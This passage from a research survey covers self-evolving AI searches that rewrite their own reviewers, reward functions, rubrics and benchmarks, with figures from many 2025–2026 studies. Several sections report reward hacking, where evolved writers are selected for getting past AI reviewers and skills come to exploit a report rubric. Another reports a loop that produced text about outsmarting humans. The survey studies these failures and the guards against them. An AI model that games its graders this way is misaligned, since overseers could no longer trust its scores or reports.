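Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or the same underlying model wrote. Conferences had accepted half of a held-out set of 100 human papers, and the baseline's reviewer accepted 45 of the 100. It accepted 64% of the baseline writer's papers and 86% of the best evolved writer's, which are 1.42 and 1.91 times its acceptance rate for human papers.

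Iacob and colleagues treat this as self-preference, which is plausible because the reviewer and the writers all ran on GPT-5.5. But the search had also selected those writers for getting past AI reviewers, so either reward hacking or papers that were actually good would produce the same figures. Papers written by a different model without that selection would help to separate these explanations.

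Their correction uses an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer takes over, the search collects the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. In the next epoch, reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. A reviewer's objective becomes

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is its accuracy on human papers that conferences accepted, p₋ its accuracy on those they rejected, and r the share of the pool it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores only 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything. The figures below are invented, but close to the real results on human papers.

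| Reviewer | p₊ | p₋ | r | Accuracy on human papers | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0 | 88% | 0.65 |
| Strict | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.73 |

The lenient reviewer would win if only the anchor counted, but the strict one wins when the pool is included. The search selected a strict reviewer of this kind, instructed to require all three of a clear contribution, sound methods and adequate evidence, and not to "be swayed by fluent writing alone". It accepted 32% of human papers and between 29% and 31% of papers by the new search's writers, so the gap in acceptance rates had closed.

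The price was accuracy on human papers, which was 80%, against 88% for the baseline's reviewer. The reported rates show where the errors fell. Of the 50 held-out papers that conferences had accepted, the strict reviewer accepted 31 and the baseline's about 42. Of the 50 that conferences had rejected, it let through only one, and the baseline's reviewer three or four. Authors of good human papers therefore paid for the correction. (The new search's own reviewer from before the pool had already dropped to 84%, so the pool accounts for only about half of the loss.)

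Equal acceptance rates are also a doubtful standard of fairness, because they are right only if the machine-written papers were as good, on average, as the human ones in this sample. If the machine-written papers were worse, the corrected reviewer still accepts too many of them, and if they were better, it now accepts too few.

The anchor can't settle this because it contains no machine-written papers. Iacob and colleagues propose keeping it as a guardrail and adding objectives to it, as the pool did. Each added objective then needs its own basis for counting a verdict as wrong. The pool's only basis was that a machine had written the paper.

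## How can a search derive its own reward function, metric or rubric?

The reviewers and graders in the Red Queen Gödel Machine judge finished work. A search can also write its own reward function, or the criteria that a judge applies. Whether this helps depends mainly on what outside the search checks the result. The check may be a fixed fitness function, a handful of labelled examples or the correct answers to a set of questions. In the most open-ended system, it is only the other agents.

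### Reward functions as code

Suppose we want a simulated four-legged robot to jump as high as possible. Rewarding the height of its torso at each time step, the obvious choice, teaches it to stand tall instead. A robot that stands at 0.34 metres the whole time gets an average reward of 0.34, while one that crouches at 0.25 metres and leaps to 0.5 metres in one step out of ten averages 0.275. Rewarding upward speed might teach it to jump, although upward speed isn't the goal either.

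The solution is to separate two levels. The robot trains on an inner reward r, which the search may rewrite freely. An outer fitness F, here the highest point the torso reaches, stays fixed and judges the trained robot. If π_r is the policy that results from training on r, the search looks for

r* = argmax_r F(π_r).

A reward function can't raise its fitness here by giving more points, because its fitness depends on how the robot behaves. One that gives a million points for lying still gets the fitness of a robot that lies still.

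Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set out this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* in 2009. Their simulated learners lived in small grid worlds, and fitness counted only the food they ate. In one world, boxes held food only in the second half of a learner's life. The best reward function there also rewarded opening boxes, so the learner already had the habit when the food appeared. The best reward can differ from fitness because learning takes time. A learner that could work out the ideal policy at once would need no reward except fitness.

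In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions as Python code. GPT-4 read the simulator's code and a description of the task, then proposed several rewards. The system trained a policy on each, and GPT-4 used the training statistics to improve the best one. On most of the tasks they tried, the resulting rewards worked better than those human experts wrote.

Testing each candidate reward requires a training run, a computational burden that Sipper and colleagues also faced when judging objective functions for mazes. Zong and colleagues describe two successors to Eureka, ROSKA and LaRes, which search over rewards and policy variants together and keep the rewards that perform best. Starting from a partly trained policy saves computation but makes the results harder to interpret, because a mediocre reward can look good if training starts from a good policy.

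### Practice at walking, a test at jumping

Iacob and colleagues used the two levels to evolve agents that write reward functions. An agent reads a one-sentence task and writes a reward for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. A fixed program then trains a new policy on that reward in simulation and scores the policy with a separate fitness measure instead of the generated reward. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward at a set speed. In the final test, they wrote rewards for jumping, which they had not practised.

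Both groups of searches evolved reward writers, and they differed only in the walking tasks. Five searches used ordinary walking throughout. The other five added trials in which two slabs, each 0.8 metres high, met at a right angle two metres in front of the robot. Trials with half-metre-wide slabs began at the 20th evaluation, and trials with metre-wide slabs were added at the 50th. The robot had no sensor that could detect the slabs, so it had to react to being blocked. On these trials the fitness gave less weight to speed and more to holding direction. The outer fitness therefore also changed slightly, but on a schedule that the researchers set and the agents could not influence.

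The best agent from each search then wrote six reward functions for jumping.

| | Ordinary walking | Added obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean height of the torso | 0.306 m | 0.365 m |
| Standard deviation over 30 trials | 0.128 m | 0.053 m |
| Median height | 0.302 m | 0.361 m |
| Searches that produced a jump | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tokens per search | 48.3 million | 53.8 million |

The slabs were far too high to jump over, so the obstacle trials did not double as practice for the final test. Perhaps the harder walking tasks favoured agents that write more robust rewards. A reward program that failed to load scored zero, and a few such failures would help explain the wide spread in the first column.

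The effect is modest, since the typical success exceeded the 0.3494-metre threshold for a jump by only about a centimetre. The difference between three and five successful searches is also weak evidence that the obstacles mattered. If they made no difference and two of the ten searches failed, both failures would fall in the first group 22% of the time. Iacob and colleagues also report matching the results of *Hyperagents* at about a quarter of the cost. The saving came from a cheaper language model, as their search used more tokens than the earlier one.

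### A metric made of small detectors

Unlike torso height, the quality of a business report has no known formula. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, a system that evolves a metric for such cases. The system also evolves the agent's skills, which are written procedures that a frozen language model can reuse. Such skills need careful selection. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which skills written by language models brought no gain over using none.

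The metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of defect. For reports, one detector might look for figures without a source and another for conclusions that contradict the data. Evolution adds, revises and retires detectors, and searches for good ways to combine them. Three kinds of evidence keep it in check:

- ten reference items with trusted labels, which the metric learns to reproduce;
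- consensus over outputs that nobody has labelled, which makes it harder to fit the ten items by accident;
- a separate set of reference items, which the search never reads and which serves only as an audit.

Ten items are very few. Suppose each is labeled good or bad, and the search tries 100 metrics that are no better than a coin toss. The chance that at least one of them matches nine or more labels is about two in three. The held-out items can expose such luck, as long as nobody uses them to choose between metrics.

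Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain from an accurate metric their evolved metric retained. They ran the same search for skills with the evolved metric and with the ground truth, or with the best available rubric where there was no ground truth. For example, if the ground truth raises an agent's pass rate from 60% to 70% and the evolved metric raises it to 69%, the evolved metric retains 90% of the gain. Double Ratchet retained between 88% and 110% of the gain on Python problems, business database queries and written reports. This result is more informative for the programs and queries, which have correct answers, than for the reports, where matching a rubric's gain shows only that the metric is about as useful as the rubric.

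Removing the guards that tie the metric to the few labeled reference items made it collapse into a detector that never flagged anything. Consensus alone can't prevent this, because such detectors always agree with one another. Removing the evolutionary routine that revises and retires the metric's parts did not cause this collapse.

Even so, the agent's skills came to exploit the rubric for reports. An independent judge detected the problem, and a single detector fixed it. A judge with knowledge of the task then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. A metric made of readable parts is easier to repair than a reward model, whose faults are hard to locate in its weights. But the repair depended on a judge outside the loop, and any fault the rubric shared with that judge would have remained.

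### A solver and a grader that take turns

Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, go further and revise a grader without any labels. In their main experiment, the solver and the grader both run on Claude Opus 4.8 and start with empty or nearly empty system prompts. The grader can use tools to inspect the solver's work, for example by opening a spreadsheet and running code on it. It then returns a score and a written critique. After each round, a third agent rewrites one of the two prompts, the grader's in odd rounds and the solver's in even ones.

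The solver's prompt changes in response to the critiques, after the third agent has checked them against the files. The third agent also compares the grader's reports with the solver's work and looks for better ways to check that work. The grader has no score of its own, so it gains nothing by marking the solver leniently. However, no outside evidence confirms that a revised grader is more accurate. Gao and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose the best version of each prompt and to decide when to stop, but they report similar performance with a fixed number of rounds and no labels.

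DUET also chooses which tasks to repeat, favouring those whose grades changed most between attempts, with a bonus for tasks it has not tried recently. A task whose grade rose from 0.4 to 0.8 comes back sooner than one that stayed at 0.9. The rule does not distinguish between changes caused by a better solver, a different grader or random variation.

The table compares DUET with SkillOpt, an existing method that rewrites only the solver's prompt. Each method ran once without labels and once with the benchmark's own evaluator, which stayed fixed. The last two rows show how often the grader preferred the same answer as that evaluator.

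| | Finance questions | Customer service | GDPval (office work) | Spreadsheet editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver at the start | 92.8% | 80.3% | 47.6% | 72.6% |
| SkillOpt, starting grader | 94.0% | 84.7% | 48.8% | 81.6% |
| DUET, evolving grader | 96.5% | 89.4% | 52.2% | 84.7% |
| SkillOpt, benchmark's evaluator | 95.7% | 83.9% | 47.1% | 83.4% |
| DUET, benchmark's evaluator | 96.0% | 86.1% | 54.9% | 84.7% |
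| Grader's agreement at the start | 67.9% | 88.7% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Grader's agreement after DUET | 75.0% | 89.3% | 78.5% | 72.8% |

DUET with a grader it made itself did better than SkillOpt with the benchmark's evaluator on all four benchmarks. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that coevolution helps. However, DUET also beat SkillOpt when both used the benchmark's evaluator and no grader evolved. Its average lead was 2.9 points in that comparison, and 3.4 points when it used its own grader without labels. So most of the advantage probably comes from other parts of the method, such as how it chooses tasks or the web searches that the third agent makes before each revision.

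On the finance questions, the grader's agreement rose only to 68.8% when the solver stayed frozen, so the grader seems to learn from a solver that keeps changing. Rewriting both prompts in every round also worked less well than taking turns, with 95.4% for the solver and 70.1% for the grader. But when the tasks came in a fixed rotation, the grader's agreement fell to 62.7%, below where it had started, and the solver still reached 95.9%. The solver made more than four fifths of its usual gain while the grader got worse, so better grading can't be the main reason for that gain.

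### Scores that must add up to the outcome

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the weights of both models and uses correct answers throughout. Its agents answer questions that need several searches, such as when the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor opened. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search.

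ARCO adds a rubric model, which writes three criteria for each action, scores the action on each from −1 to 1, and averages them into a step score s_t. If R is the final outcome, 0 or 1, the rubric model trains to reduce

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T − R)²

plus a penalty for moving away from the wording of its first rubrics. An action's reward is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, minus the average for actions at the same stage. The scores below are invented.

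| Attempt | Finds the university | Finds the year | Answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Before the averages are subtracted, the second search scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 in the first attempt and −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4 in the second. Training therefore discourages the search that went wrong, but the final step of the wrong attempt keeps a small positive score.

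The correct answers constrain the criterion in every round. As long as the step scores add up to match the outcomes, a policy can't raise its total by writing searches that merely score well with the rubric model, which can only move credit from one step to another. But the sum doesn't determine where the credit belongs. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 would fit the right answer as well as any other three scores with the same sum. The division has to come from patterns across many attempts and from GPT-5.4, which wrote and scored the rubrics that ARCO first learned from.

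As the agent changes, the scores change most, and the criteria themselves may evolve little. The loss affects the criteria's wording only indirectly, through the weights used for both writing and scoring, and the penalty keeps the wording from changing much.

ARCO gave the highest share of exactly correct answers in all six combinations of three question sets and two small language models. With Qwen3-4B on the HotpotQA set, it reached 42.8%, compared with 41.0% for the best alternative, which used only the final outcome. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 points, or 4 to 14 questions out of 500. One gap of this size means little, but six in the same direction suggest a small but real benefit.

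On HotpotQA, accuracy with Qwen3-4B fell to 39.8% without written criteria and to 38.0% with three fixed criteria for every step. Hiding the earlier steps from the rubric model lowered accuracy by only about a point. These results support writing new criteria for each step. They don't show that the rubric model needs to keep learning, because Tian and colleagues never tested freezing it alone. The closest comparison is AgentPRM, a frozen model that did between 1.6 and 10 points worse than ARCO. But AgentPRM also scores steps without written criteria, so freezing may not explain the whole gap.

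A rubric model with 0.6 billion parameters led to the same 42.8% as one with 4 billion, and one with 8 billion did slightly worse. Tian and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may keep up with a changing policy more easily.

### Keeping the solver's score out of the grader's reward

If a rubric writer earns credit whenever the solver's score goes up, the simplest way to earn it is to write easier rubrics. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DecoEvo*, tested how much harm this does. Their solver and rubric writer are two sets of written instructions for the same frozen model. New solver instructions must raise the solver's score under the current rubrics. New instructions for the rubric writer must improve the result of at least one of two audits without making the other noticeably worse:

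- The first looks for requirements that the rubrics leave out.
- The second takes two answers with nearly equal scores, decides which is better without seeing the rubric, and checks whether the new rubric tells them apart.

For example, a medical rubric might score accuracy and clarity but not check for warnings about drug interactions. Two clear and accurate answers would score the same even if only one included the warning. The second audit would pick the safer answer and reward a rubric that also scores it higher.

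A control run used the same audits to propose changes but accepted new rubric instructions if they raised the solver's score. The table shows GPT-4o's results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with official rubrics that neither search had access to.

| Method | Official score |
|---|---|
| No optimization | 40.9 |
| Solver evolves, rubric writer fixed | 41.7 |
| Both evolve, solver's score decides | 40.3 |
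| Both evolve, audits decide | 45.3 |

The control run ended with a score of 89.1 under its own rubrics while its official score was falling. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the control did worse than a fixed rubric writer in 13 and worse than no optimization in seven, while DecoEvo came first in all 15. The control differed from DecoEvo only in its rule for accepting new rubric instructions, so that rule determined whether a changing criterion helped or did harm. DecoEvo's rubrics also overlapped more with the official ones than the fixed writer's did, and the control's overlapped less.

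DecoEvo's auditors run on the same model as the solver, so they can still share its blind spots. CoEvoSkills makes grading less subjective by using executable tests, although a test may check the wrong thing. As Gao and colleagues describe it, one part of the system writes skills and another writes the tests.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) lets a solver and an evaluator adapt within a single task, without labels. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if a fixed reviewer compares their reports on the same work and finds the new one better supported, regardless of which comes first. A new version of the solver must separately win a comparison based on its own work. On 600 office automation tasks, the pass rate was 37.0%, compared with 35.4% when the evaluator stayed fixed. A different search with access to the benchmark's scores reached 42.6%. Standard deviations across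 three runs were nearly two points, so the benefit of changing the evaluator is uncertain, but access to true scores clearly helped.

### Evolving the objective itself

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) removes the outer fitness from the search. Each member of the population pairs a reward function, written as code, with a policy trained on it. In every generation, the system runs each policy under each reward function and rescales the scores so that the worst policy under that function gets 0 and the best gets 1. For example, here are invented scores for three policies for a one-legged hopping robot:

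| Policy | Reward A: move forward | Reward B: stay upright | Reward C: hop high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A pair survives if its policy is the best in the population under its own reward and also beats random actions. A and C survive, but B does not, because policy C stays upright better than policy B, which was trained to stay upright. The rule removes rewards that are too hard to learn in the time available, and often those that duplicate another. The policies' goals also evolve in Habitats, whereas every walker in POET tries to cross its obstacle course.

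A language model called the Planner reads the table, picks parents from the survivors and describes what the next rewards should encourage. A second model, the Mutator, turns each description into code. New policies then train on the new rewards, while surviving policies stay as they are.

Because no goal is given, Bolouri and colleagues judge success by how good each policy is at its own objective and how much the policies differ, rather than by the score on one task. The first measure, specialist quality, is the average along the diagonal of the table, here (1.0 + 0.8 + 1.0)/3 = 0.93. The second, behavioural diversity, is the average cosine distance between rows, here 0.62. The distance is 0 for two policies with the same pattern of scores and 1 for two with nothing in common. They also count the distinct policies that clearly beat random actions.

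In a card game and three physics simulations, Habitats finished with the highest average specialist quality. Its diversity was 1.8 times that of a version without the Planner, and 2.5 times that of a version that wrote each new reward independently. The Planner is given the diversity score, so part of this lead may come from optimizing for that score. These measures also don't show whether a behaviour is worth having. For example, a reward for holding the robot's knee at an odd angle could survive for generations if one policy did this better than the others.

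For a stronger test, the researchers chose ten objectives in the card game before evolution began and kept them out of the search. They froze 15 surviving policies from each method and, for each set, trained a controller to switch between the policies. After 10,000 training episodes, the controller using policies from Habitats won more often than the controllers using policies from the other two methods. It also did better than policies trained from scratch on each objective for 20,000 episodes. That comparison excludes the training the 15 policies received during evolution, so the method saves computation only if the same policies are reused for many later tasks.

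## Can benchmarks evolve together with the agents they test?

Most of the searches described so far changed how they scored an agent's work, while people supplied the tasks. A system can also change the tasks, as POET did with its obstacle courses. With language models, a proposer usually writes problems and a solver trains on them. The problems can then get harder as the solver improves, so they needn't saturate as a fixed benchmark does. But the system needs a way to check that each new problem makes sense and that its answer is right.

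### Tasks the solver passes about half the time

Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so the solver learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. For a pass/fail reward and a success rate of p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and zero when the solver always passes or always fails. With eight attempts per task, all eight succeed 43% of the time if the success rate is 90%. If the success rate is 50%, all eight have the same result less than 1% of the time.

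The variance measures how strong the training signal is, but not whether the task is worth learning. Guessing a coin toss also has a 50% success rate, and practice doesn't improve it.

Two systems reward the proposer based on how difficult its tasks are for the solver. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) set the reward to 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, or to zero if the solver never or always succeeds. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use 1 − 2|p − ½|. R-Zero has no answer key, so its p is the share of the solver's answers that match the solver's most common answer.

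| p | Variance | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward for proposing tasks is highest when the solver's estimated success rate is 50%, which is also where the variance in its success is highest. Absolute Zero's reward is highest for tasks that the solver rarely passes, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

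### Absolute Zero: running the code

In Absolute Zero, one model plays both roles and a Python interpreter supplies the answers. The model proposes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs them to get the output. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, the solver may have to

- predict the output for the input 5;
- find an input that gives 13, where any input that works counts as correct;
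- write the program from a description and a few examples, and pass further examples it hasn't seen.

Before accepting a program, the system checks that it runs, that it avoids certain risky software packages, and that it gives the same output when run twice. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks, without training on problems from any of them. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Larger models gained more. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps, while a 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off.

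Most of the gain came from practising on checked programs, and rewarding the proposer for picking good ones added only a little. The general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8% to 46.8% with the full method, and to 45.4% when only the solver was rewarded. The proposer still changed in that run, because it uses the solver's weights.

The interpreter checks answers but not the reasoning behind them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the loop occasionally produced disturbing text, such as an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

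### R-Zero: taking a vote

R-Zero trains two copies of a base model in turn, one as proposer and one as solver. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, as in the majority-vote training described earlier. R-Zero keeps a question for training only if between three and seven of the ten answers match that label.

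The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

Larger models peaked later, but all three declined. To see why, Huang and colleagues checked the labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, so the questions had become harder. The vote therefore became less reliable as the proposer got better at writing hard questions.

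R-Zero's largest model began to decline after 45 solver training steps, whereas Absolute Zero's larger models were still improving after 200. The comparison is rough, because the models, batches and tests all differ. In Huang and colleagues' tests, R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model at its best scored about three points higher in mathematics than one trained with Absolute Zero, although Absolute Zero trains on code.

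### Questions without an answer

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model for ten rounds. They measured an average score that peaked at 49.1% in round three and fell to 34.6% by round ten, below the untrained model's 46.2%.

One cause was that many questions had no definite answer. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of the proposer's questions valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter, only 27.6% were valid, so the filter made the problem worse. Suppose the proposer asks when a train that leaves at noon will have covered 100 miles, but gives no speed. The solver might assume 50 miles an hour in half its attempts and various other speeds in the rest. R-Zero gives its highest reward to questions that split the solver's answers this way.

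The researchers tested whether invalid questions do harm by training the solver on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired in the other. The solver's average score was 46.5% after training on the original set and 49.9% after training on the repaired one.

The questions also became repetitive. R-Zero penalises similar wording, but a proposer can change the words and numbers without changing the underlying problem. By the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that penalising repetition only within a batch lets the proposer return to old patterns in later rounds, which resembles the cycling seen in evolutionary computation.

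R-Quest, the remedy from Li, Huang and colleagues, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. The proposer then loses reward when the solver rejects a question as invalid, and gets no reward for a question that a frozen copy of the base model classifies as a repeat of any of eight others. The average score was still at its highest, 51.9%, in the tenth round.

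R-Quest also provides some evidence that a changing judge can help. Over five rounds, the best score was 51.6% when the validity judge kept training with the solver and 49.9% when it stayed frozen. However, every round replayed some of the original labelled examples, so the judge always had a fixed reference.

### The gate or the reward?

Absolute Zero differs from R-Zero in how it admits tasks and how it rewards answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately, using Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. Its gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Without the gate, any readable proposal enters the training pool.

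The solver earned reward either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreement among its own 16 answers. The proposer earned more when the solver did badly, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

In the first experiment, the solver had to predict the output of Python programs. The second used an artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers. The model had not seen this language before, and every program in it gives the same output each time it runs. Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

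| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer judged by | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | true output | true output | 71% | 61% |
| On | agreement | true output | 67% | 63% |
| On | agreement | its own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | true output | true output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | true output | its own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | agreement | true output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | agreement | its own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

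In Python, every run improved with the gate and collapsed without it. Under the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer in all 16 attempts, whether or not it was right. Agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, so these bad tasks earned more reward. Rewarding true outputs failed without the gate because the pool filled with programs whose output can vary, such as one that prints a set of words in whatever order Python stores them. The solver can't learn to predict that order, however well it reasons.

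Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate determines stability and that no reward is enough without it. Results from the artificial language complicate this conclusion. Without the gate, a solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting level, while one rewarded for agreement got worse. The solver therefore needed the gate to learn, but whether it collapsed without the gate depended on the reward. Pu and colleagues reply that a language without ambiguous programs has a gate built in. That is reasonable, but it means the gate matters most where tasks can be faulty.

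It is also unclear whether a strict gate is always enough. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training collapsed on competition problems written by people, even though those problems should pass any reasonable gate. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted at most 700 steps, which may have been too short to show such a collapse.

Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". In Python without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer had access to the true outputs. They suggest that a proposer with this access writes cleaner programs, so the solver's answers agree sooner. The paradox may not be general, since in the artificial language the solver finished at 38% when the proposer had access and 18% when it did not.

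The researchers tested how strict the gate must be by letting through a fixed share of the programs that failed its check, with neither role using true outputs. A 5% leak barely changed final accuracy in Python (66.8%, compared with 67.4% for a strict gate), but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Final accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak but fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak. The problem was therefore visible in the training figures at a much lower leak rate than in the test scores.

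Even with a strict gate, the loop runs short of new material. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. In the run that used true outputs for both roles, learning slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440. A looser gate didn't help, because the solver lacked programs of a suitable difficulty. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), a position paper, likewise argues that such loops in general often level off because they produce more data without giving the next round more to learn.

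### Proof agents and a benchmark that gets harder

Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean with self-rewriting agents like those in *Hyperagents*. The language model stays frozen, but the agent may rewrite its prompts, its tools, its procedure for finding proofs and the code that proposes further changes. It can't edit the checker, the scoring or the rules for updating the benchmark. These protected parts recheck every finished proof against the original statement and reject proofs containing placeholders for missing steps or commands that could substitute a different theorem.

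The agents don't write the new problems, which come from a fixed pool of 365. The pool has three levels:

1. 52 warm-up lemmas, each provable in a single step;
2. 57 problems from miniF2F, a benchmark that includes school olympiad problems;
3. 256 problems from PutnamBench, based on a university competition.

The active benchmark has 76 problems. If the best agent solves more than 30% of them, the system retires up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. If the best agent has solved at least 70% of the current level, the replacements come from the next level. Otherwise they come from the same level. The agents affect when harder problems arrive, but people chose those problems in advance.

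After 15 generations, the best agent tested from the coevolving run solved 110 of 244 held-out miniF2F problems (45.1%). The starting agent solved 31 (12.7%), and the better of two agents from a run with a fixed benchmark solved 78 (32.0%). Li, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder benchmark, but the evidence for this is weak. Each method ran only once, and they tested nine agents from the coevolving run on the held-out problems but only two from the fixed-benchmark run. The coevolving run had also reached 38.9% by the second generation, when at most a dozen of the benchmark's 76 problems could have changed, so more than half of its final lead over the fixed-benchmark run appeared before the benchmark had become much harder.

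The successful agents wrote a whole proof, gave it to Lean and used the error messages to repair it. Many of their new tools checked whether a lemma existed, because the language model tended to invent names. Some agents learned to split a theorem into smaller lemmas, but they often failed to combine these into a complete proof, and only complete proofs earned credit. The best agent is still far behind Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed system that solves 99.2% of the same test set with a different language model.

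Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement says what its author meant. A theorem about a number that is both greater than 2 and less than 1 has a valid proof whatever it concludes, because no such number exists. Subtraction is another trap. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula that looks right may state something else. (Some of the evolved agents also used a shortcut called native_decide, which relies on Lean's compiler as well as its small proof-checking core.)

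Drawing problems from established collections limits these risks. Li, Wu and colleagues would eventually like agents to propose the problems themselves, but the agents could then write trivial or misstated theorems, and Lean would accept the proofs. Deciding whether a theorem is worth proving would require a separate check, which Lean can't provide.

### Computer use and research reports

Many tasks have no formal checker. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through its screen, for example to make a pivot table in a spreadsheet. A program called a verifier then inspects the result. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong et al., 2026) describes CUA-SEE, which starts with tasks from OSWorld, an established benchmark, and revises both the tasks and their verifiers after each round.

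CUA-SEE revises tasks in two ways. To update the shared benchmark, it compares several agents' runs and looks for tasks that most of them have mastered. It then makes these harder or adds software features that the benchmark hasn't covered. For example, a pivot-table task might then also require a filter and a chart. To find one agent's limits, it sets harder tasks after clear successes and easier ones after clear failures. It doesn't count a run spoiled by a crash or faulty set-up as the agent's failure.

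For each new task, one agent writes a verifier that checks each requirement separately. Another agent completes the task without seeing the verifier's code, and the two then look for faults in each other's work. The resulting verifiers agreed with human judgments of the agents' runs 84.0% of the time, so verifier mistakes, as well as harder tasks, may partly explain a fall in the average score.

The agents in these tests don't learn from the new tasks, so CUA-SEE is not coevolution in Zong and colleagues' sense. It would be if developers trained agents on its tasks.

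In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues coevolve benchmarks and agents for research factuality, where the labels themselves can be in doubt. If an agent rejects a claim that the benchmark marks as true, the agent may be wrong, or it may have found evidence that the labeller missed. Changing the label would correct the benchmark if the agent is right, but would build the agent's error into the test if it is wrong. To be safe, each change therefore needs evidence that someone other than the agent can check.

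### What does a higher score mean?

The table shows how four agents scored on successive versions of CUA-SEE's shared benchmark.

| Agent | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.0% | 64.8% | 66.6% | 58.9% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 61.2% | 57.2% | 53.2% | 49.3% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 78.0% | 61.7% | 55.1% | 53.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.0% | 59.5% | 61.3% | 52.8% | 46.1% |

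Kimi's score fell by 11 points between the first round and the fourth, though the model was the same, so differences between columns don't show whether an agent has improved. The original tasks were also scored all-or-nothing, while later versions give partial credit. Agents can be compared fairly within a column, because they all faced the same tasks and verifiers. Kimi led in every round, while the order of the others changed.

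Wang and colleagues say that evolving the benchmark makes it informative again, but the harder tasks did not spread these four agents' scores further apart. The gap between the best and worst agents fell from 16 points on the original benchmark to 9 in round four. If only full passes count, it fell from 16 points to 6. The new versions do leave more room for future agents to improve.

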